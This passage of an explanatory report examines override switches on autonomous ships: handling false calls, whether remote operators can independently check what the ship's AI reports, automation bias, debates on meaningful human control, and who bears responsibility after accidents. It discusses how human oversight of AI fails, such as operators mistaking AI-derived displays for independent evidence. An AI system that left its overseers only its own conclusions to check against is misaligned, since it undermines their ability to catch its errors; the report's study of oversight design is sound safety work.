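Override calls are only partly comparable to distress calls. A distress caller has to judge whether a person is in trouble, while someone calling about an autonomous ship often has to judge whether a manoeuvre is correct. That is harder, so honest mistakes could be more common. Pranks might be rarer, because a remote operations centre is less well known than the coastguard and doesn't send out a helicopter that a hoaxer could watch.

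False distress calls and false override calls also differ in cost. In 2017, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Increase in false distress, growing concern* put the cost of a response boat at about $4,500 an hour and a helicopter at up to $16,000. An override call launches neither. But much of the work in a false alert is desk work, which a remote operations centre would still have to do. Professional Mariner's *Coast Guard urges proper registration, disposal of EPIRBs* describes a set of false beacon alerts that took just over 85 hours of searching by sea and air and more than 2,550 hours of work in command centres.

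Passenger alarms on trains and stop buttons on driverless shuttles look like an even closer match for a button on a ferry, since anyone on board can reach them. Ferry passengers might press the button needlessly at a similar rate, but the harm would differ because a stopped ferry, unlike a train or a shuttle, may drift. A ferry company could get better figures by counting needless presses during its own trials, with the button connected to an operator rather than the engines.

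### Identifying the caller

US law requires owners to register their emergency beacons. If somebody sets one off by accident, the beacon's unique number and registration details help the authorities check the owner's explanation quickly, according to the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center.

A remote operations centre could register pilots, ports, traffic services and diving companies in the same way. Their names would appear on the operator's screen when they called, which would save time and make them harder to impersonate. Registration should not be required to call, however, because that would exclude people such as kayakers and beachgoers.

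The operator also can't tell from an identity check whether a message is true, because a skipper who falsely reports an engine failure might be registered under his real name.

Strict identification is worth requiring for commands, even if it shuts some people out, because very few people need to steer the ship and the owner knows all of them. It can cause a dangerous delay, for example if an operator's login fails when the ship is two minutes from the divers. The owner can reduce this risk by having a second authorised person ready, which is safer than keeping a shared password on a note beside the screen.

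### Matching the response to the doubt

Rescue services respond to distress calls without waiting for proof that they are real. WCMU reports that when the Coast Guard suspects a hoax on the Great Lakes, five to seven people listen to the call. If one of them thinks it might be real, the Coast Guard treats it as real and sends help.

This rule suits a service whose boats do little harm when they go out needlessly. A remote operations centre can't assemble seven listeners in a minute, and its strongest response can cause a collision. It could still act on doubtful reports when the response is mild, but require more evidence before a strong one. A doubtful report of divers would be enough to slow the ship in open water. Taking joystick control near a ferry would require stronger evidence, unless there was no time to gather it.

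The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cospas-Sarsat Emergency Locator Transmitter Distress Tracking Emergency Phase Status* (2025) sets out a graded response to a new kind of aircraft beacon. Staff contact air traffic control to find out whether anyone is in touch with the aircraft, and they raise the case to the distress phase if aviation authorities confirm that it is in distress. If the beacon isn't moving, staff also check whether it is at a large airport's maintenance facility. The instruction warns that human error may cause many false alerts as airlines begin to use the devices, and a centre should expect the same when it first opens its switch to the public.

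The mildest response to the yacht skipper who misread the turn is an explanation. The operator checks the planned route, sees that the ship will turn away and tells the skipper so. If the route is wrong, the operator finds out early. But choosing how strongly to respond takes time in every genuine emergency.

Honest callers also need an easy way to withdraw a call. The U.S. Coast Guard asks people who have sent a distress call by accident to phone and report the mistake so that its crews can stand down. A centre could give the same advice to a ferry passenger who leaned on the button. The centre should confirm that there is no danger before it stops responding, because a hoaxer could otherwise cancel someone else's genuine call.

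### Asking a second source

An operator who doubts a caller can ask someone else nearby. MySailing's *US Coast Guard reminds mariners that hoax calls are no joke* describes a case off Florida in which the Coast Guard broadcast an urgent request for information, and a boater replied that no vessels in the area were in distress. The Coast Guard and local agencies still searched 65 square nautical miles before suspending the case as a suspected hoax.

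They were right to be careful, because a person who sees nothing wrong may have missed the problem. At the diving site, the crew of another boat could truthfully report calm water and no one in trouble while four people were working underwater.

The second source also has to be independent of the first. The Maritime Executive's *Great Lakes Boaters Risk Prison or Fines Due to Hoax Distress Calls* (2026) quotes a search and rescue manager who warns that misleading photos and videos on social media can set off a needless response. If ten people called the centre after seeing the same video, the operator would still have only one piece of evidence.

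If the centre refused to act without a second source, a true report from a lone witness would get no response. The operator can instead begin a mild response on one report and use a second source to decide whether to continue it, so the ship loses less time if the report is true.

### Keeping records

Logging calls adds no delay and may be the only way to catch a self-interested caller. One reported engine failure in front of a cargo ship can be put down to bad luck, but three in a month from the same skipper, all when the skipper should have given way, would justify a visit from the harbour master. The log should include the ship's track and what the operator did, so that someone can later judge whether the call was right.

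The operator who took a call for human control should not be the one who decides whether it was false, because an operator who ignored a genuine warning has an interest in recording it as false. A colleague who has the ship's track and about an hour to review it can judge the call more fairly.

With good records, a centre could also replace the invented numbers in the base-rate example. After a year or so, it would know how many calls it receives per thousand encounters and how many of those calls were real. Learning how often a needless takeover causes an accident would take much longer, since such accidents should be rare. Near misses after takeovers would give an earlier indication.

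Some people may hesitate to call if the centre records their voice and position. A fisherman, for example, might not want anyone to know where he fishes. The centre could limit who sees the records and how long it keeps them, but it needs to keep them long enough to notice a pattern of misuse.

### Punishing false callers

Hoax distress calls already carry heavy penalties. In the United States, a hoaxer faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $13,295 and the full cost of the response, according to The Maritime Executive. The Courier reports that the British coastguard has warned of up to six months in jail and fines of up to £5,000.

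It is hard to tell how well these penalties work. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Search and Rescue is NO JOKE* counted 205 hoaxes in 1990, the first year of its records, and described a steady increase every year after. There might have been more hoaxes without the threat of prison, and staff may have become better at recording them.

Existing law may not cover a lie to a remote operations centre. FOX 2 Detroit's *US Coast Guard warns of rise in fake distress calls* describes the US offence as sending a false distress message or causing the Coast Guard to attempt a needless rescue. A skipper who falsely tells a private company that his engine has failed may have done neither.

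## Whether the operator can check what the AI reports

When the harbour official calls about the divers, the ship's display shows a clear route past a small boat. The operator has a minute or two to decide whether to believe the official or the display.

Most of what the operator sees on that display comes from the same software whose output the official is questioning. If the software has missed the divers, the operator will not find them by studying that output more closely.

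### What counts as a check

Checking the AI's report means comparing it with evidence that does not depend on the AI. If the display labels the boat "small vessel, stationary", the operator can check the label by opening the live camera picture, where the diver-down flag is visible. Enlarging the label or finding the same boat in a list of nearby vessels does not check it, because the label and the list come from the same software.

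Reading the software's explanation doesn't let the operator check its course either, because the explanation cannot include anything the software didn't detect. The software might display "keeping 150 metres clear of stationary vessel" as the reason for its course. That may be the real reason, even if the course passes over four divers the software never detected.

Explanations can still help an operator decide where to look. Suppose the software has mistaken a moving ferry for part of the quay and displays "fixed structure, no action needed" beside it. The operator looks at the camera picture, sees a ferry and knows what has gone wrong. Without the explanation, the operator might not have looked there, but they needed the camera picture to discover the mistake.

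A confidence score is a number that the software attaches to its answer. A score of 97% for "small vessel" may be justified at the diving site, because the boat is a small vessel. The score covers only the categories the designers gave the software, and "boat with people under water beside it" may not be one of them. Designers can test whether answers with a score of 97% are right 97 times out of 100, but only on scenes they have collected, which are unlikely to include a hazard nobody foresaw.

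### Which parts of the display depend on the AI

The evidence an operator uses to check the AI's report may depend on the same sensor the AI uses, or on the AI's interpretation of that sensor's data. Salt on a camera lens misleads both the software and the operator. If the lens is clean but the software misreads the picture, the operator can notice the error by looking at the same picture.

| On the display | Failures it shares with the AI | What the operator can still learn from it |
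|---|---|---|
| Fused track | All the software's mistakes in detecting, matching and labelling objects | Which objects the software is allowing for |
| Raw radar | A faulty antenna, blind sectors, heavy rain | Whether there is an echo that the software has discarded |
| Camera picture without labels | Fog, darkness, a dirty lens, a frozen picture | What an object is, such as a boat flying a diver's flag |
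| AIS | Vessels that do not transmit, false positions | A vessel's name and reported position |
| Chart | Missing notices, if the ship and the centre use the same data | Whether the route crosses a closed area, if the centre's chart is more recent |
| Health status | Faults that the ship's self-diagnosis misses | Which faults the ship has found |
| Planned route | All the errors in the data from which the software calculated it | Where the ship intends to go |

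The operator has to check both the fused tracks and the planned route, but cannot use one to confirm the other. The software calculates the route to avoid those tracks, so the route passes clear of them even if they are wrong.

At the diving site, the radar, AIS, chart and health status give no information about the divers. The camera picture helps only if the flag is large enough to see. The official's call and the diving company's notice are also independent of the ship's software. The operator may find it quicker to ask the official to read out the position and times on the notice than to search a camera picture for a flag.

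An officer on a crewed bridge has more information than a remote operator, including the view from the window and the feel of the ship. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, points out that remote operators will lack such physical cues and will depend more on their technical systems. They also have no colleagues aboard to check things for them. One of Asplund and Ulfvengren's participants said that on a crewed ship you would call the engine room and get a yes or no. With nobody in the engine room, the operator has to rely on the health display or compare it with information from outside the ship. If the display shows normal propulsion but the traffic service's radar shows the ship slowing down, something is wrong.

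Sensors on shore are useful for checking the AI's reports because they don't share the ship's antenna, lens or software. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, mention a European project that proposed adding them to the ships' own sensor network to save money. They also describe small drones that could fly ahead of a ship and extend the operator's view. How well either works as a check depends on how the centre connects it. If the ship's software merges the shore radar into its own tracks and the operator sees only the merged result, the software can discard an echo that would have revealed its mistake.

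### How much a check changes the odds

In the base-rate example, four calls out of every 104 were real. Before looking at anything, the operator should therefore put the odds that a call is real at 4 to 100, a chance of just under 4%. New evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the AI is wrong than if it is right

Suppose the unlabelled camera picture appears to show the reported hazard in 80% of real calls and 4% of mistaken ones. It would then appear to confirm 3.2 of the four real calls and four of the 100 mistaken ones. When the picture appears to confirm a call, the chance that the call is real is therefore about 44%.

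The fused tracks show nothing whether the software has missed a hazard or there is no hazard. If the operator checks only those tracks and sees a clear display, the chance that the call is real therefore stays near 4%.

| What the operator sees | Times likelier if the AI is wrong | Odds that the call is real | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused tracks with no hazard | 1 | 4 to 100 | 4% |
| Camera appears to show the hazard | 20 | 80 to 100 | 44% |
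| Camera and an independent shore radar both appear to show it | 400 | 1,600 to 100 | 94% |
| Camera shows no hazard | 0.21 | 0.8 to 100 | 0.8% |

The operator can multiply 20 by 20 only if the camera and the radar fail for unrelated reasons. Two cameras facing the same sun glare can fail together, so they provide little more evidence than one.

A 44% chance means the caller is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right, but it makes taking over easier to justify. With no check, taking over after every call does net harm once a needless takeover has more than a 2% chance of causing an accident. If the operator takes over only when the camera appears to confirm the report, there are 3.2 justified takeovers and four needless ones. If half of the justified takeovers still avert an accident, the break-even risk rises from 2% to 40%. If the check takes so long that only a third avert one,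 the break-even risk is about 27%.

On average, the camera fails to confirm 0.8 real calls in every 104. An operator can reduce the risk from these missed calls by slowing the ship while looking, where that is safe, and by not ruling out a call on a blank picture alone when the caller describes something a camera would struggle to see.

### Dismissing a true call, obeying a false one

An operator who mistakes the AI's output for independent evidence can easily dismiss the harbour official. The track shows a small stationary boat, the score is 97%, the route is clear and the ship reports no faults. The first three come from a single software assessment, and the fault report has nothing to do with divers, but to this operator they look like four separate reasons to doubt the caller.

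The same confusion can lead an operator to obey a false call. Suppose someone on a beach mistakes a large buoy for a hull and reports a capsized dinghy ahead of the ship. A colleague takes the call and enters the report, which appears as a hazard symbol among the ship's own tracks on the operator's display. The operator takes the symbol as confirmation from the ship's sensors, though it only repeats the caller's report, and turns the ship sharply towards a ferry. A label with the report's source and time, such as "phone report, 14:02, one caller", would have prevented the mistake.

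A malicious caller could broadcast a false AIS position and then phone the centre about a vessel there. The AIS target and the phone call would appear to support each other, but both would come from the same person. The operator therefore needs evidence that is independent of both the caller and the AI.

Operators who learn that they cannot settle such questions from their display may start to believe every caller or none. They would be right more often if they believed none, in 100 of 104 calls, but each of the other four calls might be about a person in the water.

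### Eight operators and ten scripted scenarios

Asplund and Ulfvengren watched eight experienced people judge simulated autonomous ships in the trials for BOAUT. That project's safety case relies on the remote operations centre to deal with what the ship does not recognise. The participants came from the Swedish Maritime Administration, which runs Sweden's vessel traffic services and pilotage, and the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's road ferries and has ordered some that will eventually be able to sail autonomously.

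Each session lasted about three hours and had one participant, except for one session that had two. Participants used a think-aloud method, describing their reasoning as they worked while interviewers asked them to say more. At least three interviewers and a technician attended each session. The two researchers coded the videos separately, then agreed on their findings.

The participants used a professional traffic-monitoring system that the researchers had adapted. The simulated ships sent it their routes, camera and radar pictures, and health reports. The system also showed real vessels, using the Swedish Maritime Administration's AIS service, and software ashore calculated some warnings itself, for example when a route crossed a restricted area. Participants could therefore compare a ship's reports with information that had not come from the ship.

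The researchers chose each participant's scenarios at random from a scripted set of ten. In several, the information from the ship conflicted with the information on shore. In one, a ship announced a detour around a restricted area that the participant could not find on the display. In another, the centre received a collision warning about a ship that had detected nothing. In a third, several ships changed their routes because of the weather while one continued towards shallow water, so a participant could have noticed that it was behaving differently. In the most complicated breakdown, the engine failed first, then the AIS and then the radar.

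Participants didn't know what had gone wrong in a scenario. They could ask for information that was missing from the display, or name somebody they would contact, and the interviewers answered without revealing the fault.

#### What the participants checked

The participant who accepted a ship's turn to avoid a boat without AIS did see independent evidence of the boat in the camera picture. The picture showed why the ship had turned, but not that the new course was safe.

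In the scenario, a damaged ship chose a different strait, and the danger was that it would have trouble getting through. The participant who removed a warning and missed the broken components had looked at the new route, seen no AIS targets in the way and called this a safety check. It was a sensible check of the traffic, but the problem was the ship's condition, which was shown on a separate colour-coded panel.

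Another clue on the display was that the new route did not end at the original destination. This participant noticed but explained it away, suggesting that the ship could add the missing part later. When the interviewer asked about meeting another vessel in the passage, the participant became more cautious and said that somebody would have to watch the ship by camera or steer it.

Operators often found an ordinary explanation for a warning. Asplund and Ulfvengren suggest that operators who treat a warning as routine may know too little about the ship's systems, or may have very firm expectations about how traffic behaves. Training could help fill the gaps in knowledge. The expectations are harder to address, because they come from the same experience that lets an operator recognise a diver's flag.

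Participants often gave several possible explanations for the same event, which the researchers attribute partly to their own questioning. Nobody asks an operator working alone at night what else might be going on. A centre could have whoever takes the call ask that question, which would take a few seconds.

#### How far the trials can be trusted

The trials involved eight people from two agencies in one country. They used a prototype, so a participant who overlooked the health panel may have been unfamiliar with the display rather than especially trusting of the ship. Asplund and Ulfvengren did not count errors, so the trials can't show how often operators would miss a fault.

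The results are harder to interpret because participants were under no time pressure. They could reason slowly and discuss the scenario with several experts, which should have made faults easier to find than in a real emergency. But they also knew no ship was in danger, and might have looked more carefully if one had been. The researchers add that participants sometimes contradicted themselves or exaggerated to make a point.

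In every scenario, the ship or the centre also notified the participant. At the diving site, the operator gets no notification until the harbour official calls. If experienced people can overlook a fault after being notified, they should be at least as likely to miss a hazard they aren't notified about.

All the participants said their scenarios were highly relevant to future shipping. This supports the choice of scenarios, but it is not evidence of how common the observed mistakes are.

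### A narrow display and a complete one

Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend showing operators less as an accident gets closer. When a collision is imminent, the display should ideally show only the two vessels and any other hazards on their paths. When there is more time, it could also show the vessels' earlier movements, their predicted tracks and any signals between them. One participant said a fixed setting would not work because an operator in familiar water may hide most of the depth information, which a colleague who takes over in an emergency may urgently need.

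A display that shows less is quicker to read but can hide the evidence the operator needs to check the AI's report. If the software selects which hazards are relevant, it will leave out any it has missed. Asplund and Ulfvengren recognize the danger of oversimplifying. A control system with less variety than the ship cannot control it effectively, and the operator has to cope with the complexity of both the system and the ship.

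A reasonable compromise would be to keep the first view narrow but show one unprocessed source beside the AI's assessment. When a call comes in about a position, the display could automatically open the camera picture and raw radar for that position. The operator would not have to search through menus or rely on the software to identify the area as interesting.

### Transparency and over-reliance

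Transparency, in this field, means letting operators see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 related studies published between 2015 and March 2025. They propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. It would show how close other vessels will come, how soon, and which collision-avoidance rule the software is applying. They expect this to reduce the operator's mental load and make takeovers quicker and safer.

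Zhang and colleagues base this on a review of others' work and have not measured their proposed display in use. The display could help an operator see that the software has applied the wrong rule to a ferry, but it would help much less with the divers, because the software has applied the right rule to the boat.

The review also notes that a mismatch between the operator's picture of a situation and the system's can cause stress and impair decisions. Checking is meant to expose these mismatches. An operator who finds one will need a simple next step, such as slowing the ship while asking the caller another question, and shouldn't have to work out from scratch which picture is right.

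Zhang and colleagues distinguish a backup operator, who evaluates incoming information and decides whether to step in, from an operator who stands by until the system signals for help. If the software fails to detect a problem, a stranger's call may be the only reason the operator on standby looks at the ship.

#### What mariners say about an AI assistant

Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed mariners about AI advice in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. They collected 66 completed responses between December 2025 and mid-April 2026, about half of them from captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at images of vessels meeting at sea and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with an AI assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

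Respondents generally found the output easy to understand. They tended to disagree with statements that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements that expressed trust in it. They trusted it about as much in a crowded encounter as in a simple one. Most said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, which is unsurprising because their own answers already broadly matched the correct ones.

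The researchers wrote the assistant's output themselves, and it was always right. The survey therefore can't show whether respondents would have caught a wrong answer, or whether understanding the output would have helped them do so. A score for the rudder's influence is easy to read but doesn't show whether the software has missed a boat. Another 100 people opened the survey without completing it, and their attitudes may differ from those of the respondents.

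Respondents expressed more worry in their written comments than in their ratings. They mentioned failed sensors, GPS jamming and false GPS signals, all of which could mislead software that works correctly. Some doubted that the assistant could handle several encounters in a row. Others feared over-reliance, and one wrote that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself".

Over-reliance could also weaken checking over many years. Respondents worried that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic on their own. An experienced mariner's judgement provides evidence that doesn't depend on the AI, and a centre may have less of it if it recruits people who have always worked with an assistant. Another respondent was more hopeful and thought officers could use the time they saved to consider outside factors that the assistant might have no information about. The survey had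 no way to test either prediction.

#### What nobody seems to have measured

The ferry simulator experiments by Veitch, Cheng and their colleagues measured performance. But the danger was real in every takeover, so the experiments did not test whether people could tell a true report from a false one.

To test whether operators can check what the AI reports, researchers would send them both true and false calls for human control of simulated ships. Some calls would come with only a display that repeats the AI's assessment, and others would also include independent evidence. The researchers would count how many true calls the operators dismissed and how many false ones they obeyed. If an explanation made operators more confident without reducing either number, the centre would know not to rely on it.

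If half the calls in such a test are true, participants will soon learn to take callers seriously, and they may do much better than operators who receive 25 false calls for each true one. A realistic mix of true and false calls would require a great many calls for each participant, but a centre could spread them over ordinary shifts, provided that the simulated calls can never move a real ship.

### Whether meaningful human control is attainable

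Human control is meaningful when a person has the authority, information, time and means to change the outcome. An operator with a working joystick and no way to check the AI has the means but lacks the information. Researchers disagree about whether better design can give operators that information.

In 2024, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, argued that for some uses it cannot. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

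1. Highly autonomous systems are valuable largely because they remove people from the task, which can make it faster, more accurate and safer.
2. Control is meaningful only if the operator takes a significant part in the decision and has the expertise to evaluate it.
3. An operator who approves decisions without being able to assess them is not in meaningful control, and even an expert may defer to the machine.
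4. Poor communication at sea makes it harder to involve an operator at all.
5. Adding an operator to every important decision therefore either slows the system until it loses its advantages, or rushes the operator until the control is only nominal.

They conclude that meaningful human control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. It remains possible where AI supports a human decision or shares the work with a person who is in charge from the start.

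#### Approving without assessing

Albrecht and colleagues compare the nominal controller to somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on. They call this rubber-stamping, and it can result from a lack of expertise or from pressure to keep the system moving. An operator who looks at a fused track and rejects the harbour official's call is doing something similar, even if they are experienced, because experience at sea can't reveal a diver who isn't on the display.

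Albrecht and colleagues treat automation bias as a separate problem. An expert who could assess the decision properly gives too much weight to the machine's answer, sometimes against their own better judgement. If the operator sees the flag in the camera picture but still trusts the "small vessel" label, the check has failed even though the centre supplied the evidence. They rely on earlier research for this and don't estimate how often it would occur at sea.

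A centre might reduce the bias by having operators form a view from the caller and the camera before they see the software's assessment. Jirak and colleagues used this order in their survey but did not compare it with the reverse. This order would also take longer, so it suits a ship that is five minutes from danger better than one that is 30 seconds away.

#### Weak links

The argument about communication is strongest under water, where radio is generally not feasible. Acoustic signals are slow, and a cable limits how far the vehicle can go. Nobody ashore can follow each decision of a vehicle that is out of contact for long periods.

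A surface ship is better off, but Albrecht and colleagues point out that bandwidth at sea is low. If a ship far from land has a link that carries 128 kilobits per second, a two-megabyte camera picture takes about two minutes to reach the operator. The ship could compress the picture to 100 kilobytes and send it in about six seconds, but a flag in it might then be unreadable. Track data and labels need far less capacity, so on a poor link the operator can receive the AI's conclusions without the evidence behind them.

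The communication link is usually better near a port, and a traffic service, pilots and other vessels may be able to see the situation for themselves. The premise about communication is therefore weaker in the waters where an outsider is most likely to use an override switch.

#### How much involvement control requires

Designers have to choose between a slow system and a rushed operator only if the operator must be involved in every important decision. With an override switch, the software makes thousands of small decisions on its own, and a person steps in when there is reason to think one of them is wrong.

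Albrecht and colleagues accept that monitoring may be enough for meaningful human control where the ethical stakes are lower, but not where people decide only when and how to use the system. They also think some highly autonomous systems can do without meaningful human control if their safety is clearly demonstrated. More testing and stricter governance would then replace that control.

The dilemma is also less severe for a cargo ship because it often has more time to decide. Six minutes is a short time in which to find and persuade an operator, but a slow ship in open water can often safely delay a decision by a minute, so involving a person needn't remove all the benefits of autonomy. Albrecht and colleagues have a much stronger case in a crowded channel, where decisions follow one another every few seconds.

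#### The case for engineering control

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, take the opposite view, though they do not reply directly to Albrecht and colleagues. They define meaningful human control as the ability of a whole system of people, technology and organisation to be under human control to avoid accidents, within the limits of human ability. Designers and owners can build and maintain that ability.

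Johnsen and Park would start with the operator's tasks. In their approach, designers work out what the operator needs to know for each safety-critical decision, and how quickly, then build the display, alarms and procedures around those needs. They test the design early, including on unusual cases. After an incident, investigators find out what those involved understood at the time, and change the design accordingly. Johnsen and Park drew these steps from published research, accident reports, and interviews and workshops with experts.

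Applying their method to the override switch would mean identifying the evidence an operator needs to accept or reject a call. For the diving site, that evidence includes an unlabelled camera picture and a way to see notices that have not reached the ship. Making the operator find them in separate menus would then be a design fault.

Johnsen and Park also use an alarm guideline that allows an operator about ten minutes for each high-priority alarm, or six an hour. A lone operator watching 12 ships could then handle one such alarm from each ship every two hours, with no time left for calls from outsiders. Their example of an exceptionally fast decision is the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, where the pilots of an airliner without engine power took about two minutes to decide what to do. The pilots had long experience and an excellent cockpit, and they were in the aircraft. Johnsen and Park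 suggest allowing a ship's operator between two and ten minutes for an unexpected situation.

By that standard, good design might give the operator at the diving site enough time, if the official gets through quickly. It would not give enough time to the operator in the worked example at 14 knots, who had only one minute to understand the situation. Engineers can give that operator more time by making the ship slow down sooner or show the evidence faster, but the method has limits that its own supporters recognise.

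Other industries have had mixed results in designing for human control. Johnsen and Park point to aviation, which has worked on human factors since the Second World War and has become exceptionally safe. But they also report that a 2021–22 audit of alarm systems in the Norwegian oil industry criticised all but one installation. They cite a review of North Sea control rooms by Walker and colleagues (2014), which found that operators got poor support in emergencies. The oil industry already had design guidelines but did not always follow them.

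Asplund and Ulfvengren point out that when most of a ship's automation has broken down, its engineers may be tempted to switch off the information services and leave the operator with basic controls, partly because they would be held responsible for any wrong information. The operator would then lose the evidence those services provide when it was hardest to get elsewhere.

#### Testing the claim one hazard at a time

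Some of the disagreement is over definitions. Albrecht and colleagues want a person involved closely enough in individual decisions to be genuinely responsible for them, while Johnsen and Park want people to be able to prevent accidents. A ship could meet the second standard but not the first. An override button alone would meet neither.

For an override switch, the more useful standard is whether the operator can get independent evidence about a particular hazard in time to act on it. The same ship may meet this standard for some hazards but not others. In daylight near a port, the operator may be able to see a diver's flag on camera and get a notice of the dive from the harbour office. At night, the flag is hard to see, so the notice may be the only independent evidence. If the diving company never sent one, the operator has only the caller's report.

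Before a voyage, an owner could list the expected hazards and note for each which independent source would reveal a mistake by the AI and how long an operator would need to consult it. The list won't include unforeseen hazards, but operators will rely on the same cameras, radars and people ashore to check what the AI reports about many of them. If a hazard has no independent source, or consulting it takes too long, the owner can reduce speed, add a sensor or put a person on board for that part of the route.

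## Who answers when the switch is used, or is not

Suppose the cargo ship's owner took none of these precautions. The operator dismisses the harbour official's call, and the ship injures a diver. People who ask who is responsible may mean different things. The operator's decision helped to cause the injury, the owner may have to pay for it, and the person who most deserves blame may be a manager who gave one operator 12 ships to watch.

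### Four senses of responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses of the word, drawing on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. At the diving site, they would work like this:

- Causal responsibility: the operator's decision was one of the causes of the injury.
- Role responsibility: the operator's job included a duty to assess calls.
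- Legal liability: a court could punish somebody or order them to pay compensation.
- Moral responsibility: the operator has to justify the decision, and deserves blame if it fell short of a proper standard of care.

Porter and colleagues suggest identifying causes with the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). The divers' position, the ship's course over them and the operator's decision not to change it were together enough to produce the injury. Without the operator's decision, the ship would have turned away, so the decision was a cause. The missing chart entry was also a cause, and the test doesn't rank the two.

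A duty is reasonable only if it is clear, achievable, suited to the circumstances and compatible with the person's other duties. If a centre tells its only operator to answer every call within 15 seconds and never to leave a ship halfway through a turn, those two duties will sometimes conflict.

Liability depends on the country. In common-law systems such as England's, a claimant in negligence has to show that someone owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty was meant to prevent. A crime usually requires intention, recklessness or knowledge, although some regulatory offences don't.

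A person can be blamed for harm only if they helped to cause it, had a practical way of acting differently, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

An AI can cause a collision and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it can't be liable or blameworthy, because it is not a legal person and can't choose to act differently. An owner who says the AI was at fault has therefore identified a cause, but investigators still have to find out which people or organisations should have prevented the collision.

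### A collision after the link fails

Porter and colleagues apply these distinctions to an invented accident. An operator ashore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees that it will hit a crewed vessel unless it changes course. The link fails before the operator can act. The ship detects this and switches to autonomous operation.

It is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The ship's AI can cope with some loss of picture quality, but not this much. It fails to classify another vessel in time, so the ship makes no manoeuvre and breaks the COLREGs. The other vessel's crew can see the ship's position, course and speed on their tracking system, but not what it will do next. They wait too long for it to give way, and several of them die.

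| Who | Part in the collision | Liability | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sent no command because the link was down | Possible if the operator breached a duty of care | None for the missing command, but possible for failing to warn the other crew |
| AI developer | Supplied a system that could not classify the vessel in time | Possible, but hard to prove | Possible |
| Ship manufacturer | Judged the system safe to install | Assumed to lose a civil claim | Plausible if it could have foreseen the danger |
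| Owner | Let the cameras deteriorate | Possible, including for crimes | Plausible, because the danger was foreseeable |
| Regulator | Not analysed | Not analysed | Not analysed |

The operator's responsibility changes if they could still have warned the other vessel. Porter and colleagues imagine an operator who had no control over the ship but could have raised an alarm and didn't. That operator might deserve blame for staying silent.

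Liability may not follow the same pattern as blame. Tracing the AI's failure to particular people could be extremely complicated, so the victims' families may prefer an easier-to-prove claim against whoever designed, fitted or maintained the cameras. Under UK regulations, if a ship breaks the COLREGs, its owner or anyone else responsible for its conduct can also commit an offence, even unintentionally, unless they took all reasonable precautions.

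Porter and colleagues mention regulators only in passing, when they ask how much uncertainty regulators should accept in systems like this one, and leave them out of the diagrams. This simplifies the analysis but omits an important decision, since the ship could operate autonomously only where regulators had agreed to it.

In the accident, the switch that acts on signal loss worked, but it gave control to an AI that relied on dirty cameras. If the ship had slowed down first, the other crew might have had time to get clear. Whoever chose how the ship would respond to signal loss therefore shares responsibility for what happened next.

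### The late handover, the dismissed call and the false alarm

In a late handover, the software gives the operator control ten seconds before the ship hits a fishing boat. At 14 knots, the ship is 72 metres away and needs 400 metres to turn clear. Nothing the operator does can prevent the collision, so failing to turn isn't a cause of it under the NESS test. The operator may have a formal duty to prevent collisions but cannot fulfil it here. A negligence claim should fail because a reasonable operator would do no better, and blame would be unfair because the operator has no practical alternative.

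Investigators should then ask why the software handed over control so late. Under Rødseth and Wennersberg's rule, it should have warned the operator in time to act. If it did, and the operator ignored the warning for five minutes, the operator bears all the responsibility that the late handover seemed to rule out.

The dismissed call at the diving site is harder to judge. The operator's job included assessing calls, and they had six minutes and working controls, so their decision to do nothing was a cause of what happened. Whether they were negligent depends on what a reasonable operator would have done with the same display and the same history of false calls. They were probably negligent if they rejected the call without opening the camera picture. If they opened it, could not read the flag and had two other callers waiting, their mistake may have been reasonable, and the centre's manager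 would bear more of the responsibility.

In the false alarm, a yacht skipper honestly mistakes a buoy for a swimmer and calls the centre. The operator turns the ship, which runs aground on a sandbank. The skipper's call was a cause of the grounding, but keeping the ship afloat was not the skipper's job. A court might not accept that a passer-by owes the shipowner a duty of care. Even if it did, a careful person can mistake a buoy for a swimmer in poor light, and the skipper could not have foreseen that the operator would steer over a sandbank.

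The operator had the chart and a duty to look at it. If slowing down or turning the other way would have protected a swimmer equally well, the grounding was largely the operator's fault. If steering onto the sandbank was the only way to avoid the reported swimmer, and there was no time to check the report, it was a reasonable choice even though nobody turned out to be in the water. Investigators should judge the decision by what the operator could have known at the time.

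### When the person with the switch takes the blame

Porter and colleagues describe two ways the nearest operator can end up with too much responsibility. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a wider failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. They become a "liability sink" when they bear the legal consequences, often because they are the easiest person to sue.

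In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver was negligent. But she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. She pleaded guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division.

An override switch could do the same to an operator. It gives the operator a formal duty to be the last safeguard, and after an accident the most obvious fact is that the operator didn't press the button in time. The decisions that made pressing it useless, such as how many ships to assign or when the software should ask for help, were made months earlier in an office. The switch may then protect the owner more than the divers, because it can shift blame to someone who had no real influence over the outcome.

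Civil law softens this somewhat, because an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence. The diver's family could sue the company that runs the centre, and would probably prefer to, since it has more money than the operator. But an operator convicted of a crime would have to serve the sentence themselves, and could lose their career even without a conviction.

#### The case for a named person

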